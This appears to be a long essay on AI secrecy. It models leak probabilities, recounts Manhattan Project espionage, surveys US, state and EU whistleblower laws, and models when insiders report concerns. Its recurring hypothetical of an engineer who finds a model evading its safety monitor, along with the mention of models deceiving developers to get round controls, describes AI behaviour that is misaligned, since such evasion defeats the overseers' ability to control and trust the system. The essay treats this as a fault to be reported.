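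In *Playing the Same Game*, Becca Ebert argues that the government should treat spies and people who leak to the press consistently. She writes that to deter a future Hanssen, it must also prosecute a Snowden. She is right that press leaks can do the same kind of harm as spying, because a foreign government can read a newspaper as easily as a stolen file. Her argument about deterrence is less convincing. Hanssen already risked life in prison and relied on not being found, so he would have learned little about his own chances of being caught from the prosecution of someone who had identified himself.

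### How many people know

An organisation can also prevent leaks by telling fewer people the secret. Suppose 1,000 people at an AI company know a new training method, and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. If *p* is each person's chance and *n* is the number of people, then

chance of escape within a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that at least one person discloses the method is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 10% with 100. The table shows how this chance changes if the company also makes each person less likely to disclose the method.

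| People who know | 0.1% chance each | 0.05% chance each | 0.01% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 500 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Halving the number of people who know a secret reduces the risk of a leak as much as halving each person's chance of disclosing it. To match a cut from 1,000 people to 100, a new penalty would have to reduce each person's chance of disclosure by 90%. Nothing in the research on sentence length suggests an effect that large. The company may also need to keep the secret for less than a year. If rivals would find the method themselves within four months, the chance that it leaks before then is about 28% with 1,000 people and 3% with 100.

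The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of disclosing the secret and that each person acts independently. But one scandal may anger a whole team at once, so that leaks come in clusters. The secret is then more likely to last a year without a leak, for the same average chance per person. The benefit of a smaller group also depends on who remains in it. If the person most likely to leak is one of the 100, excluding the other 900 will help much less than the table suggests.

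Excluding people can raise the risk of leaks. Pozen describes a cycle in which officials who lose access resent it and talk more freely to the press, so the group with access shrinks again. He thinks this happened under Presidents Nixon and George W. Bush. A smaller group may also make worse decisions because nobody in it knows enough to spot a mistake.

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate the real figure in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), a study of how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. He based his estimates on three exposed scandals, including the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed. The lowest was about four disclosures a year for every million people who know a secret. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people has only a 0.4% chance of leaking within a year.

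Critics have questioned his data and his method. He assumed that the NSA's whole workforce knew about the surveillance, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. He also used only secrets that came out, which makes people look less discreet because it leaves out groups that never talked. His formula also wrongly caps the chance of exposure within one year at 63%, however many people know. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often AI researchers disclose secrets, but no better one seems to exist.

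### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build the atomic bomb combined severe penalties with strict limits on what each worker was told. Workers signed declarations that warned them about the Espionage Act, and spying in wartime could bring a death sentence. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Life magazine guessed in August 1945 that perhaps 1,000 had known the work involved atoms.

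The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from the American public and from Germany until the United States used it. Fear of punishment was only one reason. The government had also asked editors not to mention atomic research, and nearly all complied, but in March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed an article about a secret city in New Mexico and named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. Careless talk was also common, and security officers dealt with more than 1,500 cases in which project information had reached people not authorised to have it.

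The same system failed against Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and investigators identified none of them as spies during the war. Hall, a teenage physicist, approached the Soviets himself because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. Their best evidence came from decoded Soviet messages, which the government did not want to reveal in court.

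These men knew that spying was a grave crime, and their political beliefs outweighed the risk. Anyone the penalties did deter left no record.

Compartmentation limited what some of the Manhattan Project spies could give away. Greenglass, a machinist, could offer only rough sketches and descriptions of parts he had seen. Fuchs could offer far more because he worked on the bomb's theory and because Los Alamos was less compartmented than the rest of the project. Oppenheimer had insisted that his scientists discuss problems across groups, since they could not otherwise have solved them quickly. An AI company would likewise slow its work if it compartmented the researchers who develop its best training methods.

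The US government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953, so later spies would have known they could face death. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was short of money, still began selling naval codes to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He continued for about 17 years, until his former wife reported him to the FBI.

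## Lawful ways to report concerns about secret AI work

An insider can lawfully report a concern about secret AI work by taking it to a recipient named in law and following the required procedure. Intelligence staff and contractors can go to an inspector general and, through that office, to Congress. Employees of private companies can sometimes disclose trade secrets to government officials. But an insider may have permission to disclose something without protection against reprisal, or the reverse.

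### Who can use the intelligence agencies' route

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most federal civil servants take complaints of reprisal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. It excludes people who work for the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave them a separate way to report concerns.

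The 1998 act covers employees and contractors of the 18 US intelligence agencies. They can complain to their own agency's inspector general or to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, whose office covers all 18. Under the U.S. Code (2021), anyone an agency's inspector general has designated to receive these complaints must pass them on within seven days.

Handling secrets for another part of the government does not by itself entitle someone to use the 1998 act. In one case, someone accused a defence contractor of using Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products and selling them to foreign armed forces. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, records that the complainant could not use the act because their employer did not qualify. The office sent the accusation to the War Department's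 inspector general and two law enforcement agencies, which could investigate it, but the complainant had no right under the act to take it to the intelligence committees.

An AI engineer's rights would likewise depend on her company's customer. She can probably use the 1998 act if the NSA uses the model, but probably not if an army supply command does, even if the work is just as secret.

### From a complaint to Congress

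The act applies only to an "urgent concern", which usually means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in how the government runs an intelligence activity. The problem must be a matter of national security, and a difference of opinion about policy does not qualify. Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity also counts as an urgent concern, as does reprisal against someone who reported one.

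The words "problem" and "deficiency" matter for AI because a dangerous system may break no law. An engineer who shows that a model is escaping its monitor has a good case that she has found a deficiency, but the view that spies should not use autonomous AI at all is a disagreement about policy.

A complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community goes through these steps:

1. The insider reports the concern in writing and says that she intends to take it to Congress. If she cannot write it down, the office must make a written record for her.
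2. The inspector general decides whether it meets the definition and, within 14 calendar days, whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the insider may contact the committees herself. She must first notify the director, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the director's instructions for doing so securely.
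5. If the complaint is not an urgent concern, this process ends, though the inspector general can still investigate.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within three weeks. The fourth step has no deadline, so if the inspector general doubts a complaint, the insider could wait indefinitely for instructions. The act also bars courts from reviewing the director's or inspector general's actions under it.

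Only an inspector general can decide what counts as an urgent concern. Congress made this change in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. It followed a dispute in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general had found the complaint urgent and credible, but Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern.

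Few complaints reach Congress. The Intelligence Community Inspector General received seven in the six months to March 2026 and forwarded none. Three did not meet the definition, two came from people who could not use the act, one complainant withdrew and one case was still open. Seven complaints are too few to show whether the office is too strict, and one of the three that did not meet the definition was an ordinary employment grievance.

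Another rejection shows how hard it is to judge a complaint in 14 days. The inspector general rejected an allegation of abuse of authority partly because the complainant had no supporting documents and no first-hand knowledge of what officials intended. More evidence arrived after the deadline, and the office may now reconsider the allegation under its wider powers.

The office also reported "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies. It has no direct access to most of their computer systems and must sometimes rely on units led by the people it is investigating. A complaint about an AI model would probably be harder still to investigate, because the office would need both the system's logs and someone able to interpret them.

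### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, took more than eight months to reach Congress. An intelligence employee first sent the inspector general a single page in April 2025, according to Whistleblower Aid (2026), a legal organisation that represents the employee. The employee left out the most sensitive information because they did not know who would read the page. They completed the complaint on 21 May, after adding highly classified evidence that investigators had asked for.

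Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that a whistleblower complaint alleged that circulation of a highly classified intelligence report had been restricted "for political purposes", and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. The underlying intelligence included an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed a person close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*.

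Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, met her deadline. On 4 June she found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. Two days later the employee gave notice that they intended to go to Congress and asked for Gabbard's instructions. On 9 June Johnson received new evidence and concluded that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The new finding did not affect the employee's right to contact the committees. According to Whistleblower Aid, nobody told the employee about it until February 2026.

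The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's lawyers for the instructions at least once a month. Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard who took over from Johnson in October, later explained the delay in a letter to Congress. According to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*, he cited lawyers' wait for permission to read the complaint, its complex classification, a 43-day government shutdown and changes in senior staff at Gabbard's office. Her new general counsel, Jack Dever, could not read the complaint until 1 December.

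Gabbard told Fox on 4 December that nobody had informed her that the instructions were outstanding. White House lawyers then considered whether to claim executive privilege, the president's power to withhold certain communications from Congress. Gabbard approved the transfer on 30 January. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on 2 February, the day The Wall Street Journal revealed its existence. Only the Gang of Eight, a group of party and committee leaders, could see it, and they had to return it after reading it.

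Gabbard's office denied any delay and called the complaint baseless, according to the Associated Press' *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (2026). The office said the number of classified details made the review "substantially more difficult". Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House intelligence committee, read the complaint and agreed that it was not credible. Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated it as an urgent concern. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, remained concerned about its contents and the delay.

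The complaint may well have been weak, but that would not justify the delay. Congress created the fourth step so that the committees can judge for themselves when an inspector general does not find a complaint credible. The secrecy of the evidence is a better excuse, since Fox called the evidence the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern. Even so, Gabbard's general counsel could not read the complaint until nearly six months after the employee asked for instructions.

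The employee still had no instructions for meeting the committees after the Gang of Eight had seen the complaint. The employee's lawyers warned that they would contact the committees anyway. According to Newsday, Gabbard's general counsel replied that the employee or one of the lawyers, Andrew Bakaj, could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material improperly. He also pointed out that the law sets no deadline for the instructions. Bakaj and his colleague Mark Zaid, whose clearance Trump had revoked, accepted that this might be "technically correct" but threatened to sue. They would have had to persuade a judge that the ban on judicial review does not cover a failure to act.

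The instructions still had not arrived on 24 February, according to a letter from Himes and Senator Mark Warner (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They also wrote that the complaint they had read was heavily redacted, and that Gabbard's office had refused to show them the original intelligence report, citing executive privilege. By June an acting director was running the office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*). No public account seems to show that the employee ever met the committees.

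Section 306 of an intelligence bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May 2026 would require inspectors general to provide the instructions within seven days, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

### Protection from reprisal

Two other laws forbid reprisals for lawful reports. 50 USC 3234 covers actions such as dismissal, demotion or a bad posting, and 50 USC 3341(j) covers denying or withdrawing a security clearance. Congress extended both to contractors' employees in January 2018.

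An insider has to show that she lawfully reported something she reasonably believed was a violation of federal law, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The laws also list who may receive such a report, including inspectors general, agency heads and the congressional intelligence committees, but not journalists.

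These rules can protect an insider who reports ordinary mismanagement, even if the problem is not serious enough to go to Congress as an urgent concern. But they are narrower than the definition of an urgent concern in that the only danger they mention is danger to the public. If a faulty model only makes intelligence reports less reliable, the insider would have to argue that someone mismanaged the work or broke a rule.

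A person who loses a clearance has 90 days to appeal within the agency. If her report contributed to the decision, the agency must show that it would have made the same decision anyway. But the reviewer must give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat to national security. If she wins, she can get her job back, lost pay and up to $300,000 in damages. The law gives her no right to ask a court to review the outcome.

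Congress left the enforcement of section 3234 to the president, so a dismissed insider ordinarily cannot sue under it either. Once she has exhausted her agency's process, she can ask the intelligence inspector general for an outside review, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures*. The inspector general can convene a panel of three inspectors general, which can recommend but not order a remedy.

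The official record gives insiders little reason for confidence. In the six months to March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General closed six reprisal investigations. It partly upheld one complaint, from an employee who complained of unpaid work and being denied promotion twice. One of the five complaints it did not uphold came from a contractor who alleged that officials had cut off access to their computer systems and recommended that the contractor's company end the contract. Four of the six investigations appear, from their case numbers, to have begun in 2023.

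Outside reviews are slow too. The office received five requests in those six months, closed three and was still evaluating 28. At that rate, it would need more than four and a half years to clear those 28, even if no more arrived. It moved the programme to its legal office in February to speed up the reviews, so the rate may improve.

An earlier review of 190 reprisal complaints at six agencies found that the agencies had upheld only one, after 742 days, The Daily Beast reported in 2018. Some complaints surely failed because a manager had a good reason for the dismissal, but outsiders cannot read the files to find out how many. Even so, an insider deciding whether to report knows that few earlier complaints have succeeded.

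Employees of other federal contractors have somewhat better remedies. Two laws, one for defence contracts and one for civilian contracts, protect them if they report gross mismanagement of a contract, lawbreaking connected with it or a substantial danger to the public. They can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the official who oversees the contract or their company's managers. If the agency gives them no remedy within 210 days, they can sue their employer before a jury.

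Both laws exclude disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies. An engineer whose company supplies the army can therefore get a jury trial, while a colleague who does the same work for the NSA has to rely on section 3234. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen contractors' protections, but it does not appear to have become law.

### Showing a trade secret to officials

The most useful federal rule for company secrets is 18 USC 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, which the public cannot read.

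Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. A company that leaves it out can still sue an employee or contractor over a stolen secret, but it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that person.

The immunity has limits. It applies only to a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover someone who shows officials a secret training method that she considers dangerous but legal. It covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still claim that a whistleblower broke a contract. It does not stop the company from dismissing her, and it does not permit her to disclose classified information.

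The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In 2016 the insurance company Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether he meant to use them to report a crime. An engineer who copied thousands of files to report one fault would have a similar problem.

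The False Claims Act can help employees whose company has cheated the government. An employee can bring a sealed lawsuit on the government's behalf, receive a share of any money recovered, and sue if the company retaliates. An AI company might have broken this law if it took government payment for a monitored system while hiding that the monitor did not work. The employee would have to show that the monitor's failure was important to the government's decision to pay.

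### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, a law for frontier AI companies in force since January 2026, protects employees who report that a company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

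The law recognizes such a risk only if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. The definition excludes the lawful activities of the federal government, which could rule out many concerns about military AI.

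SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the act, which may be easier to prove. Companies must report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. An employee who learns that managers have hidden such a case could report the violation. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A designer of training methods might not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. An employee who wins in court can get an injunction and legal fees.

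The largest frontier companies must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report what it has done about it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety duties for frontier developers but seems to add no protection for whistleblowers. The state's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about lawbreaking, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They usually have to try to warn a supervisor before going to a public body. The law covers more people than SB 53, including those who don't work in safety, and their concern doesn't have to involve a catastrophe. A court can order the employer to reinstate the person and pay compensation.

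In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work. They can report it within the company or to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, the employer has to prove that the punishment had nothing to do with it.

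The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public interest is in imminent danger. It treats a necessary disclosure of trade secrets as lawful. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The directive can cover a danger even if the company has broken no explicit rule, because conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Ignoring a known danger may therefore be a breach in Europe, though it would be legal in most US states.

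### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would give similar protection to AI workers throughout the United States, including current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report weak security that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

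Workers could report a problem to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager who could deal with it. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. If an employer punished them, they would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could take the employer to court and ask for a jury trial. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

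The bill would fill the largest gap in federal law, which mostly protects people who report crimes or breaches of rules. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups argued that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

However, the text protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure and does not mention classified information, so a worker could not use it to justify giving secret files to an uncleared regulator. It also doesn't extend the trade-secret immunity to reports of dangers that involve no violation of the law. If a worker showed a senator a secret training method to explain such a danger, the company might argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Describing the danger in general terms would be safer.

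Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee and seems to have gone no further. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes only one AI law enacted by Congress as of August 2026, a law on sexual images.

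| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Permitted recipients | Main remedy | Does it cover classified material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence whistleblower laws | Intelligence staff and contractors | Urgent concerns, lawbreaking, mismanagement and public dangers | Inspectors general, agency heads and intelligence committees | A complaint within the executive branch | Yes, by secure routes |
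| Federal contractor laws | Employees of most other federal contractors | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and public dangers | Inspectors general, Congress, contract officials and managers | Reinstatement, lost pay and a right to sue | They give no separate permission to disclose it |
| Trade-secret immunity | Any individual | Suspected lawbreaking | Government officials, lawyers and courts | Immunity from trade-secret claims | No |
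| California's SB 53 | Risk staff at frontier companies | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities and managers | An injunction and legal fees | No |
| New York labour law | Employees and independent contractors | Lawbreaking and public dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement and compensation | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employers, authorities and sometimes the public | Compensation and interim relief | No |
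| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Lawbreaking, serious dangers and weak security | Regulators, police, Congress and managers | Reinstatement and double lost pay | It does not mention it |

### The engineer's options

The engineer who found a model evading its monitor has already told her managers. Her simplest next step is to use the classified network to tell the agency official who oversees the contract. That official probably has the right clearance and a need to know, and can order the company to fix the model. If the agency is part of the armed forces but not an intelligence agency, the defence contractor law should protect her. If it is an intelligence agency, section 3234 protects reports to a contract official less clearly than reports to the agency's head or inspector general.

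She could go to the inspector general if she thought the official would ignore her. She should start with a short summary that leaves out the agency's tasks, as the employee in the Gabbard case did, and ask where she can safely deliver the records. Her evidence is stronger than a suspicion about someone's motives because she can identify files that no recorded command could have produced.

An insider who works for an intelligence agency's contractor must also say that she intends to report to Congress. Without that statement, the inspector general can investigate but has no duty to send a credible complaint to the director. In a recent case, the Intelligence Community Inspector General stopped the urgent concern process after the complainant withdrew the statement.

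The inspector general might find that a senior official has already accepted the risk. The engineer's complaint could then look like a disagreement about policy, even if the official had misunderstood the fault. If the inspector general agreed that the complaint raised an urgent concern but did not find it credible, the engineer could ask to meet the intelligence committees. She could not safely describe the records to them until she received instructions on how to do so.

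Outside the classified system, she could report her concerns only after an authorised reviewer had confirmed that her account contained nothing classified. The trade-secret immunity would then let her explain the model's design to a federal official in confidence if she suspected fraud against the agency. If her job included managing safety risks, she might also ask California's Attorney General to investigate why the company had not reported the fault.

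Reporting to the European AI Office would be risky, even if the company sells the same model in Europe. The US immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, not foreign ones. If she sent the office technical secrets, she could be sued and, in the worst case, accused of intending to benefit a foreign government. None of the US laws in the table would protect her if she went to a newspaper.

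Now suppose a technician at the company's data centre in Texas finds the same fault in the commercial version of the model. He has no clearance, his job has nothing to do with safety, and the company has broken no law. The intelligence laws, the contractor laws and the trade-secret immunity do not apply to him, and SB 53 would not protect him even if he worked in California. Texas gives most private employees little protection beyond the right to refuse an order to commit a crime. He could write to a senator about the danger in general terms, but the company could probably dismiss him for it. Under the federal bill, he could claim his job back and double his lost pay.

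## How penalties affect insiders who have concerns

The technician in Texas might stay silent, since a warning could get him fired and achieve nothing. An insider who decides to act can tell a manager, use an authorised channel, resign or leak. A heavier penalty for leaking applies only to the last option, but it can also make an insider more wary of the others.

Insiders often try several options in turn. The engineer who found a model evading its monitor could resign if her reports had no effect. She would stop contributing to work she considers dangerous, but she would still be bound to secrecy, so she could lawfully warn the public only in general terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, according to Fortune (2026).

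### A rule for choosing between reporting and silence

An insider who weighs up the consequences will report a concern if

chance of correction × value of correction > chance of punishment × cost of punishment

An insider with concerns weighs how much she cares about getting the problem fixed against how much she would mind the punishment, which could be anything from a lost promotion to prison. She measures both on the same scale.

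Suppose an insider thinks her report has a 0.3 chance of leading to a correction, which she values at 10, and a 0.5 chance of getting her punished. The expected benefit of reporting is 3. If she rates the harm of punishment at 4, the expected harm is 2 and she reports. If she rates it at 8, the expected harm is 4 and she stays silent. The expected benefit and harm are equal when she rates it at 6.

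The same insider would speak despite a penalty of 8 if she thought the problem had a 0.5 chance of being corrected, because the expected benefit would rise to 5. An organisation that wants to hear about problems can therefore act on reports more reliably as well as punish reporters less. It also has to convince staff that it will do both, since a law against reprisals makes no difference to someone who has never heard of it or doesn't trust it.

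Some people feel they ought to speak even if nobody listens. If the insider values speaking out for its own sake at 2, her total benefit rises from 3 to 5, and she again reports despite a penalty of 8. Penalties have less effect on people like this, although a severe enough one could still silence them.

### When a harsher leak penalty leads to silence

Suppose the insider can choose between leaking and using an authorised channel. She thinks a leak has a 0.5 chance of getting the problem corrected, because publicity pressures officials, and a 0.5 chance of getting her punished.

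In a well-run channel, she sees a 0.25 chance of correction and a 0.3 chance of a reprisal, which counts as a loss of 4. She also sees a 0.1 chance that officials will punish her as a leaker for a mistake, such as showing a classified detail to someone without the right clearance. A badly run channel carries the same risks but only a 0.1 chance of correction. The table shows each option's expected benefit minus its expected loss, with silence counted as zero.

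| Cost of the penalty for leaking | Leak | Well-run channel | Badly run channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 12 | −1.0 | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| 16 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −1.8 |

If the penalty for leaking is set at 4, the insider leaks whether or not the channel for lawful reports is well run. At 12, she uses the channel if it is well run and otherwise stays silent. At 16, she stays silent either way, because she is too afraid that a mistake in a lawful report will bring the penalty for leaking. When the channel is well run, she reports lawfully only if the penalty is between about 9 and 13.

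Insiders with classified evidence have reason to worry about such mistakes, as the warning of criminal charges in the Gabbard case showed.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many real insiders switch to authorised channels when leak penalties rise. The number of complaints is not enough to determine this, because the Intelligence Community Inspector General's seven in six months could mean that insiders saw few serious problems or saw many and kept quiet.

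### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what encouraged and discouraged whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, of which intelligence was the most common.

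Organisations retaliated in 57–67% of the 30 cases. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds every unclear case. Organisations harassed 27–37% of the whistleblowers and unjustly dismissed 20–30%. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Beri and Baker also recorded what might have discouraged each person from speaking.

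| Possible discouragement | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social disapproval | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| Fear of retaliation | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 40% | 17% | 43% |
| Fear of legal consequences | 17% | 40% | 43% |
| Concern about harming the organisation | 7% | 83% | 10% |

Legal fears appear in five of the 17 cases with a clear answer (29%), though another 13 cases were unclear, so the true number could be as high as 18. Fear of retaliation appears in 72% of the 18 cases that were clear on that question. This suggests that these whistleblowers worried less about the law than about their employers. Only a fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, so an engineer with a security clearance would have more reason to fear prosecution than most of these whistleblowers did.

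Doubt that anyone would act was almost as common as fear of retaliation, which fits the rule's emphasis on the chance that the problem will be corrected. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Some probably went outside because nobody inside had acted.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But it warns that some employees will censor themselves in front of the reviewer.

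### The people who are missing

The sample includes only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent or why. This probably makes fear look less important than it is. Suppose 100 insiders discover a problem, and 80 of them fear punishment. If 10% of those 80 and 60% of the other 20 speak up, eight people who fear punishment and 12 who don't will come forward. A researcher who studied only those 20 would find that 40% feared punishment, compared with 80% of all the insiders who discovered the problem.

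Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They looked for information about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and kept quiet, but found too little to publish as data.

The retaliation figure could be too high or too low. Journalists are more likely to write about whistleblowers who suffered serious retaliation than about those whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, so lists of famous cases may exaggerate the danger. But insiders who would have faced the worst retaliation may have foreseen it and said nothing. Even an unbiased sample of only 30 cases would have a wide margin of error.

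### Experiments and formal models

In laboratory experiments, researchers can also observe people who stay silent. Participants typically play employees of an imaginary firm, watch a manager cheat for money, and decide whether to report it. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found in *Motivating Whistleblowers* that financial rewards made participants more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their other motives. The wider evidence on whether money displaces moral motives is conflicting, according to a 2023 review cited by Beri and Baker.

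*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested how legal protection affects reporting. When protection was easy to get, employees made more truthful reports but also more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on managers. Making protection depend on the facts, and not just on the employee's stated belief, reduced these problems.

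Participants in such experiments risk losing a little money, while real insiders may risk losing their careers or going to prison. The results are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

A field experiment came closer to real working conditions. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, conducted a telephone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so no manager could be sure that a particular worker had complained. The researchers knew how often the survey did this, so they could correct for it. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and reports of threats by 45%. Many workers had evidently kept quiet when an answer could identify them.

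Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel had earlier worked out the theory behind this method in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a manager threatens to punish an employee who reports him. If inspectors come only after a report, the manager knows from their visit that the employee reported him. But suppose 10% of employees report, and inspectors visit every workplace with a report and a random 20% of the others. Then only 36% of visits (10 out of every 28) follow a report, so the manager has a weaker reason to retaliate after a visit.

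In the same model, a fall in complaints can be a bad sign, because managers may have become better at intimidating their staff. Secret AI projects would be especially prone to this, because compartmentation leaves few people who could have reported any particular fault, and access logs narrow the list further.

Other economists have modelled how governments should treat whistleblowers. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) showed that the best policy depends on why people report. An insider who wants to clear her conscience may speak even if officials seldom act, while one who wants the wrongdoing corrected needs to believe that they will act. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) concluded that the best reward rises with the whistleblower's personal losses and with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law. A government that increased whistleblowers'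 losses, even unintentionally, would therefore have to pay more for the same information.

### Leo Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard led the physicists' early effort to keep nuclear research secret, and he still believed in secrecy in August 1945, when he opposed the Army's decision to publish an official technical account of the bomb. But a month earlier, he had led the best-known protest inside the Manhattan Project.

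In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. In the covering letter for an earlier version (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), Szilard compared the signers with Germans who had not protested against their government's crimes. He wrote that the Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by protesting, while the signers risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge. He thought it important to put their moral opposition on record, however small the chance of influencing events.

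Szilard may have underestimated the danger. On the day he wrote the covering letter, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act (Dannen 1995, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point.

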